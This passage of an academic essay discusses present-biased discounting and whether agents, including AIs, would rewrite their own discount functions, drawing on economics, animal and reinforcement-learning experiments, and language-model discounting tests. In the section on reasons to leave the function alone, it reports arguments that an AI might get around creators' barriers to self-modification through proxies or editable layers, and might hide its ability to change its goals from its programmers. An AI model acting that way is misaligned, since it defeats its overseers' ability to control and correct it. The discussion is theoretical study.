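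Strotz noticed that people also prefer their commitments to start later. They resolve to save from next month, or to give up smoking after the weekend. The American army used to offer volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which he thought appealed to people who wanted the security of the army, but not yet. Shops advertised instalment plans with no payments for the first two months. He also gave the example of an engagement, which usually comes before a marriage.

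### Putting the rewrite off

A naive agent has no reason to rewrite itself. In the food example, it expects the second self to eat 0.25 anyway, so it already values the future at −2.079. A rewrite would give the same value, so even the smallest penalty for rewriting would deter the agent.

An agent that sees the problem may still fail to act. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) study a person who can complete a task once, such as arranging a pension, at an immediate cost c, and receive a benefit v in every later period. The person's true bias is β, but they believe their later selves will have a milder bias, between β and 1. A rewrite has the same structure if it takes computing time or testing now and improves the agent's choices from the next period on.

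Completing the task now is worth

−c + βδv/(1 − δ)

and completing it in the next period is worth

βδ[−c + δv/(1 − δ)]

The second is larger when (1 − βδ)c > βδv, or roughly (1 − β)c > βv if δ is close to 1. The left side is what the agent saves, by its present weights, when it delays the cost. The right side is the value it places on the one period of benefit it loses.

With β = 0.7, the agent prefers to wait a day if the immediate loss from the rewrite is more than about 2.3 times the daily benefit. Suppose the loss is 3 and the benefit is 1 a day. Acting today counts as a loss of 3. Acting tomorrow counts as a loss of 2.8, which is 0.7 × 3 for the rewrite plus 0.7 × 1 for the missed day of benefit. The agent faces the same comparison every day. If it always believes it will act the next day, it never makes the rewrite, even though three days of benefit would make up for the loss.

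A sophisticated agent avoids this. It calculates that waiting two days would cost 0.7 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.5, which is more than the 3 for acting now, so it will accept a delay of one day but no longer. It therefore acts on the first or second day. An agent waits forever only if it underestimates its future bias, but a slight underestimate can be enough. If it believes that its later selves will have a β of 0.76, it expects tomorrow's self to compare a cost of 3 for acting with 0.76 × 4 = 3.04 for waiting another day, and so to act at once. It leaves the job to that self, whose β is really 0.7 and who also puts it off. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any underestimate of the bias, however small, there is some task that the agent will delay forever, although for any given task a small enough underestimate does no harm.

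They also show that adding a better option can leave the agent worse off. Suppose the agent could make a cruder change, such as an exponential approximation, giving up 1 unit of utility now to gain 0.6 a day. If this were the only change available, the agent would make it immediately, because waiting a day would mean a discounted loss of 0.7 × (1 + 0.6) = 1.12, which is more than 1. But when the thorough rewrite is also available, the agent plans to make that instead because it is worth more in the long run, then keeps putting it off and makes neither change.

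A program whose discount function is written in its code can look up its own β, so it should be sophisticated in this respect. A system that acquired its bias through training might have no accurate description of it and would be more likely to postpone the rewrite. It could schedule the rewrite to run automatically the next day. Both the cost and the benefit would then lie in the future, β would cancel out, and the agent would approve any change that was worthwhile in the long run. But tomorrow's self will want to cancel the timer, so the agent may first have to bind itself by making the timer hard to cancel.

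### Reasons to leave the function alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an artificial general intelligence might keep its inconsistent preferences even if it understood all this. The simplest is that it can't change them, perhaps because its creators have prevented it. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would hold, since a system that stands to gain from a change will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. It might build a second agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer of software that it is free to edit. How hard it would try depends on what it stands to gain. In the food example, no first self would give up more than 9 per cent of its food to control the second, so a barrier would hold if getting around it took more food than that. The same barrier might fail if the stakes were larger or the agent lived longer.

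An agent that can edit itself may do it badly. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent that always chooses an option whose current discounted value is within a small margin ε of the best. If a faulty modification does harm only at step t, the agent can lose ε/γ^(t−1) at that step, where γ is the discount factor, even though the loss looked no larger than ε in advance. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the worst-case loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to everything the agent could still achieve by step 67. This result assumes exponential discounting. Hyperbolic weights fall more slowly, so the loss would presumably grow more slowly too. Still, any agent that discounts the future has a reason to be careless about modifications whose faults will show up late, and a change to its discount function could easily be one of these.

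Miller and Yampolskiy's next reason is that the agent might dislike changing. Its utility function could penalise self-modification, which would have the same effect as a higher cost c. A present-biased agent counts an immediate penalty in full but weights the later benefits by only β, so this dislike could easily make it postpone the change forever. Omohundro thinks a built-in revulsion at self-modification would fail for the same reasons as other barriers, since the agent could have a proxy make the change.

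They also suggest that an agent might accept a conflict within its preferences because it values both sides. They compare such an agent to someone who wants to marry a very charitable person, knows that such people often neglect their families, and still wouldn't choose to stop minding the neglect. The comparison doesn't fit discounting well. To end the conflict, that person would have to give up something they care about now, but an agent that fixes today's weights to dates keeps all of today's preferences about dated rewards.

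A better reason of this kind would be that the agent wants its later selves to decide for themselves. Miller and Yampolskiy rule this out by definition. They argue that if the agent found its later self's choices acceptable, it would already share that self's preferences, leaving no inconsistency. This follows only if the agent cares only about what it receives and when. Parents can think their adult child spends money unwisely and still not want to control the spending, and an agent could take the same attitude to its later selves. A program that only adds up discounted rewards has no such attitude, so this reason wouldn't stop it from rewriting its discount function.

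Binding might also take fewer resources. In the food example, an illiquid asset and a rewrite lead to the same meals, so the agent should use whichever takes fewer resources. Rewriting has an advantage when later needs are uncertain. In the model by Amador, Werning and Angeletos, the planning self restricts the spending self because the spending self exaggerates its needs. A spending self with β = 1 has no reason to exaggerate, and chooses what the planning self would have chosen at every level of need. A rewrite therefore removes the losses that remain even under the best minimum saving rule. It also corrects how the agent spends wages and other new resources that an earlier self can't lock away. But a mildly biased agent loses so little under such a rule that it would hardly bother with a rewrite if it could already bind itself easily.

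Rewriting also takes time that the agent could use for something else. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AI whose intelligence is growing explosively and which is racing to capture resources across the universe. Because the universe is expanding, even the few nanoseconds needed for a rewrite would put some resources permanently out of reach, so the AI might wait. But this is a reason for only a short delay, which would do the agent almost no harm. If it discounts by the day, its weights will change by less than one part in a trillion over a few nanoseconds. The delay becomes serious only if the agent keeps finding something more urgent to do, as O'Donoghue and Rabin's procrastinator might. Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that an AI might hold off to avoid revealing to its programmers that it can change its own goals. That delay could be much longer, and until the rewrite every self would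 go on breaking its predecessors' plans.

### Learned and chosen patience

People can't edit their discount functions, but their patience changes. Strotz thought parents teach children to discount at a constant rate, which amounts to a rewrite that starts today. In the food example, a child with β = 0.5 would prefer no change to this rewrite. Teaching can therefore produce exponential discounters where no present-biased self would have chosen to become one. Designers are in a similar position to parents, and Miller and Yampolskiy urge them to give an AI time-consistent preferences from the start if they can.

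However, someone can learn to follow plans without learning to make far-sighted ones. Strotz reports his colleague S. A. Thore's observation that an inconsistent spendthrift may behave more conservatively than a consistent planner who discounts at a high constant rate.

In *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference*, Becker and Mulligan (1997) model a consumer who makes an effort, such as getting an education, to discount future utilities less. They use the model to explain how wealth, mortality, addictions and uncertainty affect patience. Making an effort to become more patient seems at first to conflict with the food example, in which becoming patient immediately makes the first self worse off.

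The difference lies in which discount function the agent uses to judge the change. Suppose the future holds 10 units of pleasure, and an effort today would raise the consumer's weight on it from 0.5 to 0.6. Becker and Mulligan's consumer counts this as a gain of 1, from 5 to 6, and makes the effort if its disutility is less than 1. An agent that judges changes by its present values would keep using the weight of 0.5. The future would still be worth 5 to it, so the higher weight would give it no reason to make the effort.

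Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges future outcomes by the utility function it will have at the time. They prove that such an agent will modify itself, for example by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the highest possible value. Becker and Mulligan's consumer stops well short of this because becoming more patient takes effort. An AI might be able to edit its preferences with almost no effort, and if it judged changes the same way, it would have little reason to stop at a sensible degree of patience. People's efforts to become more patient are therefore weak evidence that an AI would make the rewrite Miller and Yampolskiy describe.

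Skog (2001), in *Theorizing about patience formation*, calls a person patient to the extent that future consequences motivate their actions. By that definition, making an effort now to become more patient later seems to require some patience already. A present-biased agent has enough, because it gives extra weight only to the present and weighs distant dates against each other much as a patient agent would. It therefore has a motive to make its later selves patient, even though it has none to become patient itself.

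In 2019, Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no model of agents that have time-inconsistent preferences and can pay to make them consistent. They thought this was because people have so little ability to change their preferences. Economists have since developed models in which agents choose how to discount. Noor and Takeoka (2022), in *Optimal Discounting*, describe a current self that makes a mental effort to empathise with its future selves. For a reward of utility u at delay t, it chooses the weight D that maximises

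D × u − φₜ(D)

where φₜ is the cost of the effort, which rises more steeply for longer delays. If the cost for tomorrow is 10D², the best weight is u/20, up to a maximum of 1. A reward worth 10 then gets a weight of 0.5, and one worth 16 gets 0.8. This fits the common finding that people are more patient about larger rewards. *An Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) explains discounting by limited attention, which larger rewards attract more of and which thins out when the agent has to spread it over a longer period.

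Noor and Takeoka (2026), in *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, limit the total effort a self can put into empathizing with its future selves, so effort spent on one can leave less for the others. An agent might prefer $300 in two periods to $100 now, but reverse that choice if it will also receive $200 in one period either way, because the $200 uses up some of the effort that had made the $300 attractive. The limit could also explain why people become more patient with age, since the young have more future to think about.

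In these models each self chooses its own weights but not its successors'. This limit matters when every self's capacity for effort increases. Noor and Takeoka show that in a three-period saving problem, such an increase leads a naive first self to save more but may lead a sophisticated one to save less, because the extra capacity can increase its disagreement with the next self.

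## Whether present-biased agents in fact bind themselves

An agent has a reason to bind or rewrite itself only if it expects to break its plans and would give something up to prevent that. Some pigeons bind themselves in the laboratory. People do too, but fewer than the theory suggests, and rarely when they have to give something up to do it. It isn't clear that the people who bind themselves are the ones who expect to break their plans.

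### Pigeons that give up an option

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, let pigeons choose between two seconds of immediate access to grain and four seconds of access after a four-second delay. The birds always took the smaller reward. Rachlin and Green then added a choice T seconds earlier between a key that led to the same two options and a key that led only to the larger, delayed reward. The birds kept both options and went on to take the smaller reward when T was short, but chose the key that ruled out the smaller reward when T was long.

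Hyperbolic discounting predicts this switch. With k = 1 per second, the two rewards are worth 2 and 4/5 when the bird can have the first immediately. T seconds earlier, they are worth 2/(1 + T) and 4/(5 + T), and the second is worth more if T is above 3.

In *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), Ainslie gave ten pigeons a small amount of food immediately if they pecked a key and a larger amount later if they didn't. Most pecked it on more than 95 per cent of trials. Pecking a key of another colour beforehand stopped the tempting key from becoming available, but only three of the ten birds learned to do this consistently. Those three didn't peck the early key when it no longer had this effect, so they weren't just pecking any key that lit up.

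### A learner that binds itself from experience

The pigeons needn't have foreseen anything, since they had many trials in which to learn which key led to more grain. *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2010) showed how such learning could work. Its program has 1,000 units, each with its own exponential discount factor, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each unit estimates the value of every situation. After each step, it moves its estimate for the previous situation part of the way toward the reward received plus its discounted estimate for the new situation. The program averages the units' estimates and tends to choose the option with the higher average. It is therefore a composite agent, and the even spread of its discount factors makes it discount almost exactly hyperbolically, with k = 1.

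Given a choice between 10 after one step and 50 after fifty steps, the program chose the 10 about 5.2 times as often as the 50. A hundred steps before that choice, it could keep both options or leave itself only the 50, and it removed the 10 about 2.3 times as often as it kept both.

Constantine and Patience, the household with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, show why separate estimates matter. On the day of the choice, they take 10 now over 15 tomorrow, because the average value is 10 for the first and 9.75 for the second. The next table gives their estimates one day earlier, after they have learned from experience that they will take the 10.

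| A day before the choice | Constantine's estimate | Patience's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both options | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Leave only the 15 | 3.75 | 9.6 | 6.675 |

The average favours binding, but a learner that stored only the averages, 10 and 9.75, would multiply both by the same number to move back a day, so it would still prefer to keep the 10 available. Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested three other learning models proposed to explain hyperbolic discounting, and none of them bound itself. According to *Discounting of reward sequences* (2014), one of these models did precommit in unpublished simulations after a small change that made its discounting depend on the reward still to come instead of the total for the trial. Separate units are therefore probably not the only way to get this behaviour.

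The program values keeping both options less because it has kept them before and then taken the 10, not because any part of it predicts what a later self will want. It ends up choosing as a sophisticated agent would, but only in situations it has encountered many times, so it would have no such protection the first time it faced a choice.

Like the pigeons, the program binds itself more often when the gap before the choice is longer. Steeper discounting makes binding less likely when the gap is five steps but more likely when it is a hundred, because from far enough away a steep hyperbolic discounter hardly distinguishes between the two delays and chooses by the size of the reward. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don’t Let Me Do That!*, conclude that the most impulsive agents can have the strongest preference for binding. Consistent with this, a brain-imaging experiment by Crockett, Braams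 and colleagues (2013), in *Restricting Temptations*, found that the chance to precommit helped people choose larger, later rewards more than willpower alone did, especially if they were impulsive.

A single patient unit can also determine whether the program binds itself. Reducing the number of units from 1,000 to 100 lowered the highest discount factor from 0.999 to 0.99, and the program stopped binding itself on the task tested. Raising that one unit's factor to 0.999 restored the behaviour. A reward 150 steps away retains 22 per cent of its value at a factor of 0.99 and 86 per cent at 0.999.

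### Later agents with many horizons

In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues applied the idea of many discount factors to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the values. Their agent estimated values for several exponential discount factors at once and combined them into an approximately hyperbolic value. Learning over several horizons often improved its play in Atari games, but the researchers didn't test whether the agent would bind itself.

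There is reason to expect that it wouldn't. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin et al., 2025) gives a formula for this kind of averaging in which each exponential estimate is calculated as if all later choices will be the best ones for its own discount factor. In the household, Constantine's estimate for keeping both options would still be 5, since he expects to take the 10. Patience's would rise to 9.6, since she expects to wait for the 15. The average is 7.3, which beats the 6.675 from binding. But they can't both get their way, and when the day comes they take the 10. No unit's estimate is ever lower for keeping options open than for binding, so the agent would never give up anything to bind itself. It has the same discount curve as the 1,000-unit program but is naive about its later choices.

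More recent work has looked for better ways to calculate hyperbolic values, such as the gradient-based method for continuous control by Schultheis and colleagues (2022). Moore and colleagues asked whether the extra calculation is worthwhile when an AI has to model a present-biased person, such as a health app deciding when to encourage someone to do physical therapy. In simulations where the app had to learn how its environment worked, it did better by treating a hyperbolic discounter as an exponential one, even if it knew the person's true k. The usual exponential substitute has a factor of e^(−k), which is Strotz's tangent. They proved that, under their assumptions, an app using this factor never misses a necessary reminder, and they derived a more patient factor with which the app sends fewer unnecessary ones. These experiments used only simulated people in small environments.

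### Savers, smokers and gym members

Three field experiments in the Philippines offered people ways to bind themselves. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank to offer 710 current and former clients an account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of these clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. A year later, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were more likely to open the account, as one would expect if at least some of them foresaw its effects.

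Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers a contract to deposit money for six months, then take a urine test and forfeit the money to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent signed up. Smokers who were offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the difference was still there in a surprise test at 12 months.

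Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) shows that accepting a commitment can leave people worse off. People were offered an account that required regular deposits, with a penalty for missed deposits that they chose themselves. Of those offered the account, 27 per cent accepted, and 55 per cent of those who accepted defaulted and paid the penalty. John argues that they chose penalties too small to change their behaviour, as people only partly aware of their present bias would. People whom the study measured as present-biased and aware of it were less likely to accept and less likely to default, perhaps because they could tell that the contract was too weak for them.

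Take-up is therefore a risky measure of foresight. Carrera and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of a gym. Some of the contracts they offered rewarded people only for going often enough, and others only for going rarely enough. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, which is of no use to someone fighting a tendency to skip the gym. Take-up had little relation to how present-biased people were or thought they were, and information that made them more aware of their bias reduced demand. Carrera and colleagues conclude that much of the take-up came from people misjudging what the contracts were worth to them.

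Random error wouldn't by itself make present-biased women more likely to open a savings account, so it doesn't explain the Philippine results. But because such error is possible, an experiment should also offer a commitment that nobody with the suspected bias would want.

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) reports that most experiments find only a weak taste for commitment and little or no willingness to pay for it. It also points out that markets sell few products whose main purpose is commitment. Personal trainers and apps that block websites are exceptions, but not many people use them.

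*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports an experiment that compared demand for commitment with demand for flexibility. Participants could choose a lower-value voucher that protected their privacy, or wait and decide later, when a more valuable but more intrusive voucher might tempt them. When choosing early was costly, 10 per cent still did so, and when waiting was costly, 14.4 per cent still waited. The gap is small, but it suggests that participants valued flexibility at least as much as protection from temptation.

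### Why demand might be low

In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015), Laibson argued that even his own theory predicts little demand for commitment under realistic conditions. Binding themselves stops being attractive to people when the burden of a task varies unpredictably, when the commitment itself costs something, or when they underestimate their bias.

An example shows how much the first two matter. Suppose a chore's cost varies from day to day, uniformly between 0 and 1, and each day's delay adds a penalty on the following day. The agent is fully sophisticated, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. Each self does the chore if today's cost is less than 0.7 times the cost it expects from waiting. The agent can instead bind itself today to do the chore tomorrow whatever the cost, which averages 0.5. The next table counts costs from tomorrow onwards, so β doesn't affect the comparison.

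| Penalty for each day's delay | Unbound self acts if today's cost is below | Expected total cost, unbound | Gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

When delay is cheap, the agent procrastinates but also benefits from waiting for an easy day, so binding would make things worse. When delay is expensive, it hardly procrastinates. Binding helps only in between, when the penalty is between about 0.27 and 0.93, and it is never worth more than 0.05. A small fee or a form to fill in could cancel that. So the fact that someone refuses to bind themselves doesn't show that they are naive. (A commitment with an exception for very bad days would do better, but someone would have to check what counts as a bad day.)

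### Reversals without a self-control problem

Gabaix and Laibson offer a more radical explanation. They describe an agent that is perfectly patient but can't see clearly what future rewards will be worth to it. For a reward at delay t with true value u, the agent imagines the reward and gets a noisy signal s, which is right on average but has an error variance of σ²t. It also knows that rewards of this kind have an average value of μ and a variance of v. Its best estimate combines the two:

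estimate = μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ²/v

The further away the reward is, the less the agent trusts its signal and the closer its estimate stays to μ. If μ is zero, the average estimate is u/(1 + αt), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = α.

With α = 1, this agent matches the hyperbolic agent from the Monday and Tuesday example. On Monday its average estimates are 8 for the 16 and 10 for the 30. On Tuesday it sees the 16 clearly but estimates the 30 at only 15 on average, so it tends to switch. But it won't pay on Monday to have the 16 removed. It expects to have better information on Tuesday and no worse preferences, so it wants to leave the decision until then. An outsider who knew both true values could help by removing the 16, but the agent has no reason to ask for that.

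A naive present-biased agent also reverses its choices and refuses to pay for commitment, so low demand for commitment isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The following table lists some observations that could distinguish them in agents with no other reason to value flexibility.

| Observation | Sophisticated and present-biased | Naive and present-biased | Patient with noisy foresight |
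|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on Monday to remove the 16 | Yes | No | No |
| Pays after learning that it will reverse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reverses less with better forecasts of rewards | No | No | Yes |
| Values a mediocre reward more when it is further away | No | No | Yes |

The second row is probably the most useful, because it separates the two agents that behave alike at first. An experimenter could show people their own record of reversals, make sure they expect the reversals to continue, and then offer an effective commitment at a small price. Carrera and colleagues did something similar, and demand fell. This could be evidence of noisy foresight, but people who learn about their present bias may also realise that a particular contract is too weak for them, as in John's account. The test would therefore need a commitment that can't fail, such as removing the tempting option.

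The bottom row shows a stranger prediction, that a below-average event can look better from a distance than close up. Suppose events of some kind are worth 1 on average and this one is worth 0.5. With α = 0.1, the average estimate of its value ten periods ahead is 0.75. Discount weights below 1 cannot produce this effect, because they always reduce a positive value.

Some evidence supports the third row. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which people divided work between now and later more patiently when they had to think for an hour first. They also cite a study by Liebman and Luttmer in which older workers learned how much their pensions would grow if they retired later, and the share working a year afterwards was 4 percentage points higher. These results show that poor foresight contributes to impatience, but not that it is the only cause, and Gabaix and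 Laibson accept that present bias exists alongside it. Their model also doesn't easily explain the behavior of Ainslie's three pigeons, which worked to remove one of two rewards despite plenty of practice with both.

### How language models trade sooner against later

Researchers have given language models some of the tests that psychologists use on people. The usual one is the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. Researchers use the answers to estimate k, the discount rate in a hyperbolic discount function, with delays measured in days. Someone who takes $11 today over $30 in a week has a k of about 0.25 or more.

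In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found discount rates (k) of 0.0025 and 0.0016 for two small Qwen3 models and 0.0016 for both Gemini and Claude. The human comparison group in the original research had a k of about 0.013. A reward 100 days away keeps 86 per cent of its value at a k of 0.0016 and 43 per cent at the human rate.

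Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested seven newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model answered the questionnaire 30 times in each condition, with the questions in random order. All seven were patient at first, with median values of k between 0.0003 and 0.006. Ozer and Nti then told them to imagine being under pressure.

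| Comparison | Change in k |
|---|---|
| Story of repeated failure and criticism, in a new conversation | 1.4 times |
| Request to imagine pressure, in a new conversation | 2.8 times |
| Same request, after the model had already answered once | 12.6 times |

The first effect disappeared when Ozer and Nti left out answer sets with the same letter for every question. The second came from four of the models, while GPT-5.6, Kimi and Claude Sonnet didn't show it. In the third case, answers shifted towards immediate rewards in 87 per cent of 209 conversations. Ozer and Nti think the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer. That is more plausible than a sudden loss of patience, since the same words had much less effect in a new conversation.

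The low values of k also look less like a settled preference under closer questioning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised or lowered the later sum until a model changed its answer. The smaller Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, changed its answer on 26 of the 27 questions, and the sums at which it switched implied a median k of 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire score. When it reasoned in writing first, it changed its answer on only 10. In one case it took $31 immediately over $620 in a week, citing immediate needs. Thinking longer made this model stick with the immediate reward more, whereas Gabaix and Laibson's theory predicts that an agent that thinks harder will be more patient.

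In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested, including several that reason at length, didn't become steadily less willing to wait as the delay grew and the extra payment shrank. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to focus on the future. A measured discount rate k may therefore depend on the prompt as much as on the model. *EconEvals* (2025) addresses this by pairing its test of patience with scores for how consistently the model answers and whether it can do a related task with only one goal.

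Larger models do better when a question has a right answer, so the confusion in small models isn't a safe guide to how the strongest ones behave. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one, two or five years that only the $20,000 could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mostly on which option was listed first. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time.

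None of this establishes present bias, even in a model with a stable k. Every question in the Kirby questionnaire offers the smaller sum today, so an exponential agent could answer many sets of questions the same way as a hyperbolic one. To find a reversal, a researcher would have to add the same delay to both options, then let the model choose again when the smaller sum became available.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) had models choose at each of 20 steps whether to take a reward of 1 and stop or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. They ran the task 84,540 times on eight mostly small or older models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. In some runs, they gave the model a role, such as a child who craves the reward. About one run in six ended with the model taking the reward of 1.

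Discounting can't explain most of this apparent failure of self-control. The 1 is always available immediately, while the 2 gets closer at every step. An agent that finds the 2 worth waiting for at the first step should find it even more attractive later, whatever the shape of its discount function. Only 6 per cent of agents took the 1 at the start, so roughly two thirds of those that gave in did so after waiting at least once. Their explanations shifted from mostly craving in the early steps to mostly weighing costs and benefits in the late ones, and they mentioned fatigue more often. The models may have been acting out a familiar story about waiting, or there may have been a small chance of a lapse at every step. A discounting agent would have no reason to bind itself in this task, because its preference for waiting would only get stronger.

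### The offer nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to have offered a language model the chance to bind itself. Researchers have changed models' time preferences, but they chose the new preferences themselves, without input from the models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which multiplied its odds of favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies a similar method to advice about taking money now or later.

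The pigeon experiments would be easy to adapt to language models. A model could choose repeatedly between a small amount of computing time now and a larger amount later, in a task where more computing time helps. If it reliably reversed its choices, the experimenter could offer, well before the next choice, to remove the smaller option for a fee. The offer should come in a new conversation, because Ozer and Nti's results suggest that a model may treat a follow-up question as a hint. Some trials should offer to remove the larger option instead, to check whether the model accepts any commitment it is offered. The experimenter could also vary whether the model sees a record of its earlier reversals. A model that paid only after seeing the record would have been naive until then, while one that never paid might predict its reversals unreliably, or might value the flexibility more than the fee.

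## Whose discount rate a rewrite would install

A single present-biased agent that rewrites its discounting has to favour one of its selves over the others. A composite agent also has to choose among its subagents. Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8, give each other equal weight and are present-biased as a household. If they could change how the household discounts, Constantine would want a factor of 0.5 and Patience 0.8, and there are arguments for several values in between.

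### The candidate rates

Strotz's consistent planner acts on the exponential function that is tangent to its discount function at zero delay. For a composite agent, the tangent's rate is the weighted average of the subagents' rates, so taking the tangent is much the same proposal as averaging the subagents. In continuous time, Constantine discounts at 69 per cent a day and Patience at 22 per cent, so the tangent's rate is 46 per cent, a daily factor of 0.63. In daily steps, the nearest equivalent is the household's discount factor from today to tomorrow, which is 0.65.

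Another candidate is the household's long-run discount rate, which is the same as Patience's. Likewise, a quasi-hyperbolic agent's δ is the discount factor of its patient subagent. Installing the long-run rate therefore in effect puts the agent's most patient part in control.

Neither rate matches what the household wants today. The household gives a benefit ten days away a weight of 0.054. A constant factor of 0.65 would cut this to about a quarter, 0.013, and a factor of 0.8 would double it to 0.107. The gap between the two rates can be much wider. Barro's *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model* considers a consumer whose discount rate is 52 per cent a year at first and falls towards 2 per cent for distant years. The tangent would commit this consumer to discounting at 52 per cent a year forever.

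Strotz himself doubted the tangent rate. He trusted people's choices between distant dates, which favors the long-run rate, since only the flatter part of the discount function affects those choices. Barro gives a different reason for the long-run rate. A household that can bind itself now could probably have done so long ago. If it had settled all its plans then, every date from now on would have been far away, and it would have discounted them all at the long-run rate. But this argument doesn't apply to an agent that has only just become able to rewrite itself.

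The rate may instead be that of whichever subagent is in charge when a rewrite becomes possible. If Constantine controlled the household that day, he would install 0.5. Similarly, the eldest in Strotz's family of brothers can put the estate in an irrevocable trust, or be extra generous to his favourites while he still has the power. Strotz saw no neutral standpoint from which to judge this, and thought the ethical questions "unanswered if not unanswerable".

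Climate economists have a similar disagreement. Pakhnin compares Nicholas Stern, who discounts the welfare of future generations at 0.1 per cent a year on ethical grounds, with William Nordhaus, who infers a rate of 1.5 per cent from market interest rates. Stern's rate gives people living a century from now 90 per cent of the weight of people today, while Nordhaus's gives them 23 per cent. The estimated social cost of carbon emissions in 2020 is $299.60 with Stern's discounting and $35.30 with Nordhaus's.

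### How the weights have to shift

An agent that permanently gives each date the weight it has today doesn't need to choose a single discount rate. In a composite agent, though, this changes how much each subagent counts.

Suppose the household fixes its weights on day 0. It then gives utility on day τ + t the weight

Σ wᵢδᵢ^(τ+t) = Σ (wᵢδᵢ^τ) δᵢ^t

When day τ arrives, that utility is t days away. If the subagents now have weights wᵢ(τ), the household gives it a weight of Σ wᵢ(τ)δᵢ^t. The household will carry out every plan it made on day 0 only if these two expressions are proportional for all t. Exponential functions with different factors can't stand in for one another, so each subagent's term has to match separately. This gives the rule that Millner and Heal derived:

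wᵢ(τ) = wᵢδᵢ^τ / Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ^τ

Each subagent's weight must be proportional to its initial weight multiplied by its discount factor to the power of the time elapsed. For the household, this means:

| Days since the rewrite | Constantine's weight | Patience's weight | Household's factor to the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.650 |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | 0.685 |
| 5 | 9% | 91% | 0.774 |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 0.797 |

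On day 0, the household still takes 10 immediately rather than 15 a day later, but from day 1 onwards it always waits. Patience's weights equal her shares of the household's original discount function at delays of 0, 1 and 10 days. She dominated only the household's plans for distant dates before the rewrite, but after it she dominates the choices the household makes when those dates arrive.

The household can follow this rule without adjusting its weights over time. Millner and Heal show that giving each subagent a constant weight and counting each one's lifetime utility from day 0 produces the same result. The weights seem to shift because Constantine's lifetime utility, as he calculated it on day 0, hardly depends on what happens on day 10, so he isn't losing anything then that he valued much at the start.

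The shift can be faster or slower in agents with other mixtures of subagents. In the quasi-hyperbolic agent, the subagent that cares only about the present has a discount factor of 0, so its weight falls to zero after one period and the patient subagent takes full control. That is why this agent's best rewrite is to set β to 1 starting tomorrow. In the hyperbolic agent, whose subagents' factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shift never ends. Subagents with factors above 0.9 have 10 per cent of the weight at first and 65 per cent after nine periods, but some more patient group is always gaining weight relative to them.

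### A household that never rewrites itself

Without a rewrite, the household returns to equal weights every morning. It still needn't behave erratically. Suppose Constantine and Patience share a stock of food, always eat the same meals, and have logarithmic utility. The household's weights on all dates, including today, add up to

½(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) + ½(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5

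Today has a weight of 1, and the rest of the future has a weight of 2.5. As in Phelps and Pollak's saving problem, a self with log utility divides its stock in proportion to these weights, so the household keeps 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71, of its food each day. An exponential agent with log utility keeps a share equal to its discount factor. The household therefore acts as if it had a constant factor of 0.71, although this is not the factor of either member or the household's factor between any two particular days.

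Barro showed that in continuous time the effective rate is always an average of the agent's short-run and long-run rates and can be close to the long-run rate. For the consumer whose rate starts at 52 per cent a year, the effective rate is 5.2 per cent.

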